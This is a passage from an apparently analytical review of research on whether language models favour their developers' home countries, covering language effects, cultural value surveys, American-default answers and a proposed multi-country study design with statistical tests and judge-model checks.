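Across all the disputes, asking in the language associated with a claimant raised a model's odds of naming that claimant by about 80 percent. Asking in English made almost no difference for famous English-language claimants, because models named them in every language. So someone who asks in English is the least likely to hear about Popov or Santos-Dumont.

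The researchers included magnetic resonance imaging as a control because its main claimants are all associated with English, so no national language should give one an advantage over another. They found little or no language effect there. The control offers limited reassurance, because results for English-language claimants hardly changed in the other disputes either.

None of the eleven models has a Russian developer, so favouritism towards the developer's country cannot explain why Popov appeared so much more often in Russian. A more likely explanation is that Russian text about the radio mentions Popov more. Mistral's more favourable answers about France when asked in French may have a similar cause.

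The models did not divide neatly by their developer's region in how often they named a single inventor and left out every rival. The American Grok 4.3 and the Chinese Qwen3.6 Plus did so most often, in 11 to 12 percent of answers, and the American Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the Chinese Seed 2.0 Lite did so least often, in 1 to 2 percent. These rates do not show which claimants a model favours. The researchers say they could not test whether models favour claimants from their developer's country, because only the dispute over printing had a main claimant from China.

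### Whose values do models share?

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* gave ten Chinese and ten American models two questionnaires that thousands of Chinese and American people had answered. One has 36 statements about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and authority. The other, part of the World Values Survey, asks how justifiable 19 actions are, including divorce, euthanasia and terrorism. The researchers calculated how closely each model's pattern of answers resembled each person's, on a scale from −1 to 1.

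All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the values survey, their similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher. This gap was only 0.03 smaller in Chinese models than in American ones, and on the moral questionnaire the researchers found no difference between the two groups of models. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, reduced this tendency only slightly.

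The moral questionnaire probably exaggerates the American lean. Even the Chinese participants' average answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. But the values survey did not have this problem, and on the moral questionnaire the models leaned much further towards Americans than the Chinese average did.

Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, tested models with a survey developed by the psychologist Geert Hofstede, which places countries on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Two DeepSeek models gave answers closer to those of the United States than to those of China in every condition, even when prompted in Chinese and instructed to answer as Chinese people. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, by contrast, gave answers close to China's when prompted in Chinese.

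Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, reached the opposite conclusion, that models reflect the values of the country where they were developed. They asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with statements from an online debating site. The American models generally agreed that unpaid internships should be banned, while the Chinese models tended to disagree. The researchers interpret this as greater acceptance of hierarchy in the Chinese models.

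The study's main comparison kept only the statements on which the American and Chinese models disagreed, which was bound to make the two groups look different. It also used English answers from the American models and Chinese answers from the Chinese models. The results for all relevant statements in English support the study's conclusion much less. On every Hofstede dimension, the two American models differed from each other by more than the American average differed from the Chinese average. On long-term orientation, the two averages were identical. Qwen's answers fit Chinese culture fairly well, but DeepSeek's did not.

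Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, also found little sign that models match their home culture. They had three small models answer as people of a given country, sex, age and education, then compared the answers with real people's. The Chinese model Qwen3-4B was furthest from the Chinese respondents, and neither the American Gemma nor the Polish Bielik was closest to its own population.

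This is weak evidence. The test used only one question, how important God is in the person's life, and it used Slovaks in place of Poles because the survey had no recent Polish data. More than half of the Chinese respondents gave the lowest possible answer, which made China easier to match for a model that gives nearly the same answer every time. The published figures also conflict. Czolgowski and Iyasele write that Gemma answered 7 out of 10 for almost everyone, but the average Chinese answer was 2.8. Those answers would put Gemma more than 0.4 from China on their scale from 0 to 1, but they report a distance of 0.20.

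### Resembling a culture and favouring it

A model resembles American culture if it gives the answers that Americans give, and favours American culture if it rates that culture, or treats its members, better than the facts warrant. A model can do either without the other. According to *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), the American model Llama 3.1 resembled Iran more closely than it resembled India or France, but that is no reason to think it rates Iran highly. DeepSeek's values resemble those of Americans, yet in Chang and colleagues' study it rated China higher than American models did.

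A model can rate a culture more harshly because it shares that culture's values. American respondents found corporal punishment less justifiable than Chinese respondents did. A model whose answers match the Americans' might give a low rating to the American states that still allow corporal punishment in schools.

Suppose this model also marks down a Chinese school for hitting pupils. If it marks down an American school equally for the same thing, it is applying an American standard consistently. Someone may object to the standard, but the model isn't favouring American schools. It would be favouring them if it excused the American school. A values questionnaire cannot distinguish these cases because it doesn't include judgements of the two schools.

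*Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025) found that GPT-4o matched or outperformed models built for particular countries on questions about local customs and norms. Knowing those customs doesn't mean that GPT-4o prefers them.

Treating one country as the normal case is the nearest thing in this research to ethnocentrism in Sumner's sense. *Location Not Found* measured how often models do this with the United States, using 44 questions about local facts such as the emergency phone number. For example, when asked in French when the constitution was signed, one model gave the date of the American constitution.

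Some American answers are also right elsewhere, so the researchers subtracted the matches they would expect by coincidence:

American default = share of responses that include the American answer − share expected by coincidence

In languages other than English, the average was 24 percentage points (50 − 26). Individual models ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 42 for Grok 4. The 32 models included Chinese models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi families, and almost all of the 32 had a clear American default.

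In a Chinese model, this default assumes a country other than the developer's. Even in an American model, it involves no praise, since a model can give the American emergency number without rating America above other countries.

### Why would a Chinese model lean towards America?

Chinese and American models mostly show bias in the same direction on these tests, so the main cause is probably something they share rather than a bias towards the developer's country. Training text is the obvious candidate. About half of the text on the web is in English, so Chinese developers who need as much text as possible will end up using a lot of it.

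Training text is only part of the explanation. *Location Not Found* compared base models with their post-trained versions, and the American default was stronger after post-training in every family. The post-trained models also listed more answers to each question, and the American answer was often one of the additions. The increase in the number of answers correlated with the increase in the American default at 0.95. Perhaps pretraining makes the American answer the easiest to produce, and post-training encourages the model to offer extra answers.

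*Made-in China, Thinking in America* suggests two other shared causes. Developers everywhere train models to be harmless, and American participants scored much higher than Chinese ones on concern about harm. Some Chinese developers may also have trained their models on the output of American ones, as OpenAI has alleged DeepSeek did. Either could unintentionally give a Chinese model American values.

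The same causes would affect American models, so their resemblance to Americans isn't evidence of loyalty either. Only the amount by which they resemble Americans more than Chinese models do could be a home effect. On the values survey, the combined effect for both countries was 0.03.

Developers can try to change a model's cultural leaning. Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural (In)Competence*, report that DeepSeek removed text reflecting specifically American views from the training data of its V2 model, and that V2 then did worse on tests of American values. But in Luther and Brown's survey, the later V3 and V3.1 models were still closer to the United States than to China.

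## How could one study combine the necessary controls?

No study so far appears to combine all the controls needed to rule out the rival explanations. *PowerBench* tested many models and swapped the nationalities in each request, but there is no correct refusal rate to compare its results with. Cao and colleagues had real share prices as a standard and could supply missing news, but they compared only two models. The design proposed below combines methods that researchers have already used separately.

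### Which models should take part?

The study needs several developers in each country so that a tester can tell a national pattern from one company's habits. It also needs at least three countries, because comparing American and Chinese models alone gives only the sum of two home effects. Models from a third country provide a separate estimate of the shared rating, though not necessarily a neutral one.

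Twelve developers would be a workable sample, with four each from the United States, China and South Korea. South Korea is a practical choice because Naver, LG, SK Telecom and Upstage have all built their own models. These studies usually include only one developer each from France, the United Arab Emirates and Russia.

The tester chooses one post-trained model from each developer in advance and also tests its base version if the developer has published it. *Location Not Found* compared the two versions in model families from the United States (Gemma, OLMo and Granite), China (Qwen and GLM) and the United Arab Emirates (Falcon), so the comparison is possible for developers in several countries. But most leading commercial models have no public base version, so the comparison would cover fewer developers than the rest of the study.

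The base and post-trained versions of a model should get the same prompt. Bladon and Bent told only the post-trained versions that both sides had valid perspectives. When they also told the base versions of Qwen and Mistral this, the estimated effect of post-training changed little, by at most 0.31 log-odds. They suggest using models such as OLMo, whose developer publishes intermediate versions, to find out which stage of post-training introduces a preference.

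### Which groups should the models judge?

The models should judge their home countries, invented countries, and uncontested real countries. A country is uncontested if no developer in the study is based there and it has had no recent dispute with a country where one is based. Judgements of these countries show how a model treats a country when there is no obvious reason to take sides.

Loaiza and colleagues used other countries in this way when they compared six models' press-freedom scores for 180 countries with experts' scores. All six models scored countries too low on average, especially the freer ones, so a home country could look underrated even if the model favoured it. They therefore fitted a line to each model's scores for other countries and measured how far its home country was from that line. China was 11.5 points above the line for DeepSeek and 9.2 points above for Qwen. The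 United States was 9.5 points above for Gemini and 8.1 for ChatGPT, and the United Arab Emirates was 1.9 points above for Falcon. Loaiza and colleagues count Mistral as the exception, although they also report a small positive figure for it.

These may be the strongest signs so far that American models favour the United States. But if DeepSeek and Qwen also put the United States well above their lines, the high scores would be part of the shared rating. The combined study should therefore measure how far each home country falls from each model's line. For China, this comparison supports a home effect, because Gemini and Falcon both put China below their lines.

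The models should also take a minimal-group test with arbitrary labels. The tester could then check whether models that favour an assigned group also favour their developer's country. With twelve models, the correlation would have to be about 0.58 or higher to be distinguishable from zero, so the study could detect only a strong relationship.

### What should the models do?

Three tasks cover different parts of the definition of favouritism. In the allocation task, the model divides grants between two researchers with the same record, and it can put one ahead of the other only by giving the favoured researcher less than the most they could have received. In the rating task, it scores countries on matters that an outside index also measures, such as press freedom. The last task has questions with known answers, such as which of two countries has the higher life expectancy.

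The correct answer should flatter the home country in half of the factual questions. Suppose a Chinese model gets 20 percent of these questions wrong when the correct answer flatters China and 32 percent wrong when it doesn't, a gap of 12 percentage points in China's favour. The unflattering questions might be harder, so the tester subtracts the foreign models' average gap on the same questions. If that average is 5 points in China's favour, the estimated home effect is 7 points.

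The tester repeats every task under different conditions:

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| Identity line in the prompt | None, the true developer and country, or a foreign developer and country |
| Language | English, Chinese or Korean |
| Information about the countries | Supplied or withheld |

This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 conditions. If each condition had 200 items for each of the three tasks, and every item were repeated with the two countries swapped, each model would give 21,600 answers. That is realistic, since *PowerBench* collected 20,664 from each of its models.

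The tester has to translate the whole prompt, not just the question. In Bladon and Bent's test of Mistral, the score for China was −3.02 when everything was in English. It rose to −1.09 with a Chinese question and an English account of the dispute, and to −0.03 with an English question and a Chinese account, so most of the language effect came from the account. Bladon and Bent used Claude to translate and warn that a model's choice of words could influence the results, so professional translators should write or check the translations.

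A prompt in Korean may also suggest a Korean user, so the prompt should state the same country for the user in every language. This may matter little, because Abboud and colleagues found that models leaned only slightly towards the user's stated country, and the effect was statistically significant in just one of seven models.

When the tester withholds information, the prompt should contain an unrelated text of the same length, because a longer prompt could itself change the ratings. The supplied text should draw on sources from all three countries. The tester should also record refusals separately in every condition, because *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* found that refusals can change with small differences in the prompt.

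### How many independent results would the study have?

The study would produce about 260,000 answers from the post-trained models, but at most twelve independent results about developers. Thousands of answers from one model give a precise estimate of how that model behaves, but do not show how another company's model would behave.

The right unit of analysis depends on the claim:

| Claim | What the study needs many of |
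|---|---|
| This model favours the United States | Prompts and wordings |
| This company's models favour the United States | Models from the company |
| American companies' models favour the United States | American companies |
| Companies everywhere build models that favour their own country | Countries |

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen made 3.3 million calls to 18 models, which is ample for studying how those models respond to labels. But OpenAI made fifteen of the models and Anthropic made the other three, so a test of home effects on the same models would cover only two developers, both American. *PowerBench* has 24 models from 16 developers, seven American and nine Chinese.

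A sign test is the simplest way to judge whether developers lean towards home more often than chance would explain. It treats each developer as a coin flip. If *k* of *n* developers lean home, and *k* is more than half of *n*, then

two-sided p = 2 × (number of ways to get *k* or more heads in *n* flips) / 2ⁿ

Finding an effect in at least 6 of 7 developers is like getting at least six heads in seven coin flips, which happens in 8 of the 128 possible sequences (7 with exactly six heads and 1 with seven).

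| Developers leaning home | Calculation | p |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 6 | 2 × (6 + 1) / 64 | 0.219 |
| 6 of 7 | 2 × (7 + 1) / 128 | 0.125 |
| 7 of 7 | 2 × 1 / 128 | 0.016 |
| 9 of 12 | 2 × (220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 | 0.146 |
| 10 of 12 | 2 × (66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 | 0.039 |

Bladon and Bent found that 6 of 7 developers leaned home, and Loaiza and colleagues found 5 of 6. Neither count would be surprising if developers leaned home only by chance. If three quarters of all developers lean home, even a study of twelve would have only a 39 percent chance of finding the ten or more required by the test. With 24 developers, the threshold is 18, and the chance of reaching it rises to 61 percent. A team with a limited budget should therefore reduce the number of prompts before the number of developers.

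The sign test ignores the size of each developer's home effect. It also assumes that the signs are independent, but they aren't quite, because the tester compares all four American developers with the same foreign average. A permutation test avoids both problems. The tester calculates the average home effect, then recalculates it for every other way of assigning four developers to each country. There are 34,650 possible assignments, including the real one. If the real assignment gives a larger home effect than nearly all the others, the developer's country probably matters.

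Even this result would apply only to the three countries in the study. If models from all three favoured their developers' home country, a sign test with countries as the units would give a p-value of 2 × 1/8 = 0.25.

The tester should choose one main comparison before seeing the results, because 18 conditions and three tasks give 54 comparisons for each model. At the usual 5 percent threshold, two or three would look significant by chance even if the model had no preference. The tester should also decide in advance what counts as no effect. Chen did this by requiring the data to rule out an effect of more than one point out of ten in either direction. Without this rule, a tester could report no home effect just because the study was too small to detect one.

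### Are developers really independent?

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that when two models both answered a four-option question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors on rough numerical estimates, which means that 30 answers carry about as much information as 1.65 independent ones.

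Despite these figures, twelve developers can count as more than one or two in a test of home effects, because a mistake about China that every model makes cancels out when the tester compares models. Similarity among developers from the same country is a problem when it has nothing to do with the country itself. For example, three Chinese companies might train their models on a fourth company's outputs, a practice called distillation, and copy a quirk that happens to favour China. The tester would then count one accident four times. If the twelve developers were six pairs of copies, a result of 10 out of 12 favouring their home country would become 5 out of 6, and the p-value would rise from 0.039 to 0.219.

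Distillation across borders has the opposite effect. If a Chinese company trains its model on an American model's answers, the two models will become more alike and any home effect will look smaller. Training on the same web text also does this. A null result might therefore mean that developers are copying one another, not that a company working alone would build a neutral model.

Developers don't always disclose these links. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* describes a Google model and one from the company Writer that gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong, though its researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A tester could look for such pairs using questions unrelated to countries, then repeat the analysis counting each pair as one developer. This check might miss weaker links. The same paper found that models from the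 same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no detectable difference in shared errors between models of the same family and others.

The problem may grow as models improve, because better models share more of their errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that this trend is stronger in post-trained models.

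### Can another model judge the answers?

Ratings, allocations and factual answers can be scored without a judge. The tester may need one to recognise refusals or to decide which country a written answer favours. Researchers often use a language model as the judge because human judges are slower and more expensive, but its judgements may also favour some countries.

If a judge favours the United States equally in every answer, its bias cancels when the tester compares two models, but not if the judge is more lenient towards models that resemble it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, so it can also overlook a false belief about a country.

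We can't predict the direction of a judge model's bias from the country where it was developed. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner agreed less with statements about international relations when it was told that a Chinese person had written them. The American model Grok 2 had a similar bias. No bias was visible on environmental topics, so a judge that looks neutral on one subject may not be neutral on another.

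Hiding the countries' names is the most direct check, but the tester also has to hide other clues to their identity. When Abboud and colleagues replaced only the names, the judge GLM-4.7 could still identify both countries in 45 percent of the cases involving an active conflict. After they also disguised capitals, leaders and other identifying details, the figure fell to 10 percent. Masking hardly changed how uneven their main judge, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the answers. It had a larger effect on which country Claude judged the answers to favour, both for the United States and for Israel. Israel's share of the verdicts fell from 78 to 50 percent. GLM-4.7 was also biased towards one of the placeholders, "Country X" and "Country Y", so the tester should swap those too.

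A second judge from another country is a useful check on the first. The Chinese model GLM-4.7 gave higher unevenness scores than Claude, but the two judges' scores supported the same conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons. *PowerBench* used a DeepSeek model to identify refusals and had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano recheck five models. On the original English requests, the DeepSeek judge found refusals in 16.0 percent of answers and the OpenAI judge in 12.0 percent. For DeepSeek's own model, the figures were closer, at 11.8 and 10.1 percent. The DeepSeek judge could have been slightly lenient towards its own developer's model, or that model's refusals might be easier to recognise.

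Two judges can still share a bias, so people should code a sample of the answers. In Abboud and colleagues' study, two people coded 50 pairs. When both they and Claude named a favoured country, they agreed 96 percent of the time. This doesn't rule out a shared bias, because the coders could also see the countries' names and may have shared Claude's assumptions. The combined study should use coders from all three home countries, hide the countries' names from them, and report whether coders from different countries disagree.

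### What would each pattern of results mean?

Some patterns would point clearly to one explanation, while others would leave several open:

| Pattern | Most likely explanation | Does it stay ambiguous? |
|---|---|---|
| Models from all three countries rate the United States too high by the same amount | A mistaken shared rating | No, if the outside index is sound |
| The home effect disappears when every model gets the same information | An information gap | Partly, because one-sided information could also hide a preference |
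| The home effect appears only after post-training | Choices made in post-training | Partly, because the test may miss a preference in the base model, and the effect may be unintended |
| The home effect is equally strong before and after post-training | Pretraining text | Partly, because the developer may have chosen that text or had no alternative |
| The preference moves to whichever country the identity line names | A readiness to favour an assigned identity | No |
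| Models from every country favour China more when asked in Chinese | An effect of language, not a home effect | Yes, because the cause could be Chinese text or an attempt to suit the reader |
| Only Chinese models favour China more when asked in Chinese | The developers' Chinese text or their post-training in Chinese | Yes, unless base versions show the same pattern |
| A model favours an arbitrary group it has been assigned to, but not its home country | A label effect | No |
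| A model overrates its home country but divides grants equally | Favourable descriptions that don't affect how it treats people | Yes, because the equal split may be a reaction to an obvious test |
| A model refuses both praise and criticism of its home government | Required silence or general caution | Yes, because the refusals may still protect the government |
| The home effect remains with equal information, no identity line and all three languages, and the ratings are too high | Favouritism towards the developer's country | Only about its cause and whether the developer intended it |
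| The study detects no home effect | No effect, or one too small to detect | Yes, unless the results rule out any effect large enough to matter |

Several explanations may apply at once, which is why the tester should combine the conditions instead of changing one at a time. Suppose the Chinese models have these average home effects on a ten-point scale:

| | Information withheld | Information supplied |
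|---|---|---|
| Base versions | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Post-trained versions | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Supplying information removes 0.3 points from both versions, and post-training adds 0.5 points whether or not the models have the information. The simplest explanation is that an information gap accounts for 0.3 of the 0.8 points and post-training for the other 0.5.

But if the post-trained versions scored 0.0 with the information, the two effects would no longer simply add together. Post-training might have made the models answer confidently even when they have little information, which would magnify the effect of the original information gap. Or it might have given them a real preference for China that the supplied articles were strong enough to override. To separate these explanations, the tester could supply weaker or more mixed evidence, and check whether post-training also makes the models more confident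 about uncontested countries they have little information about.
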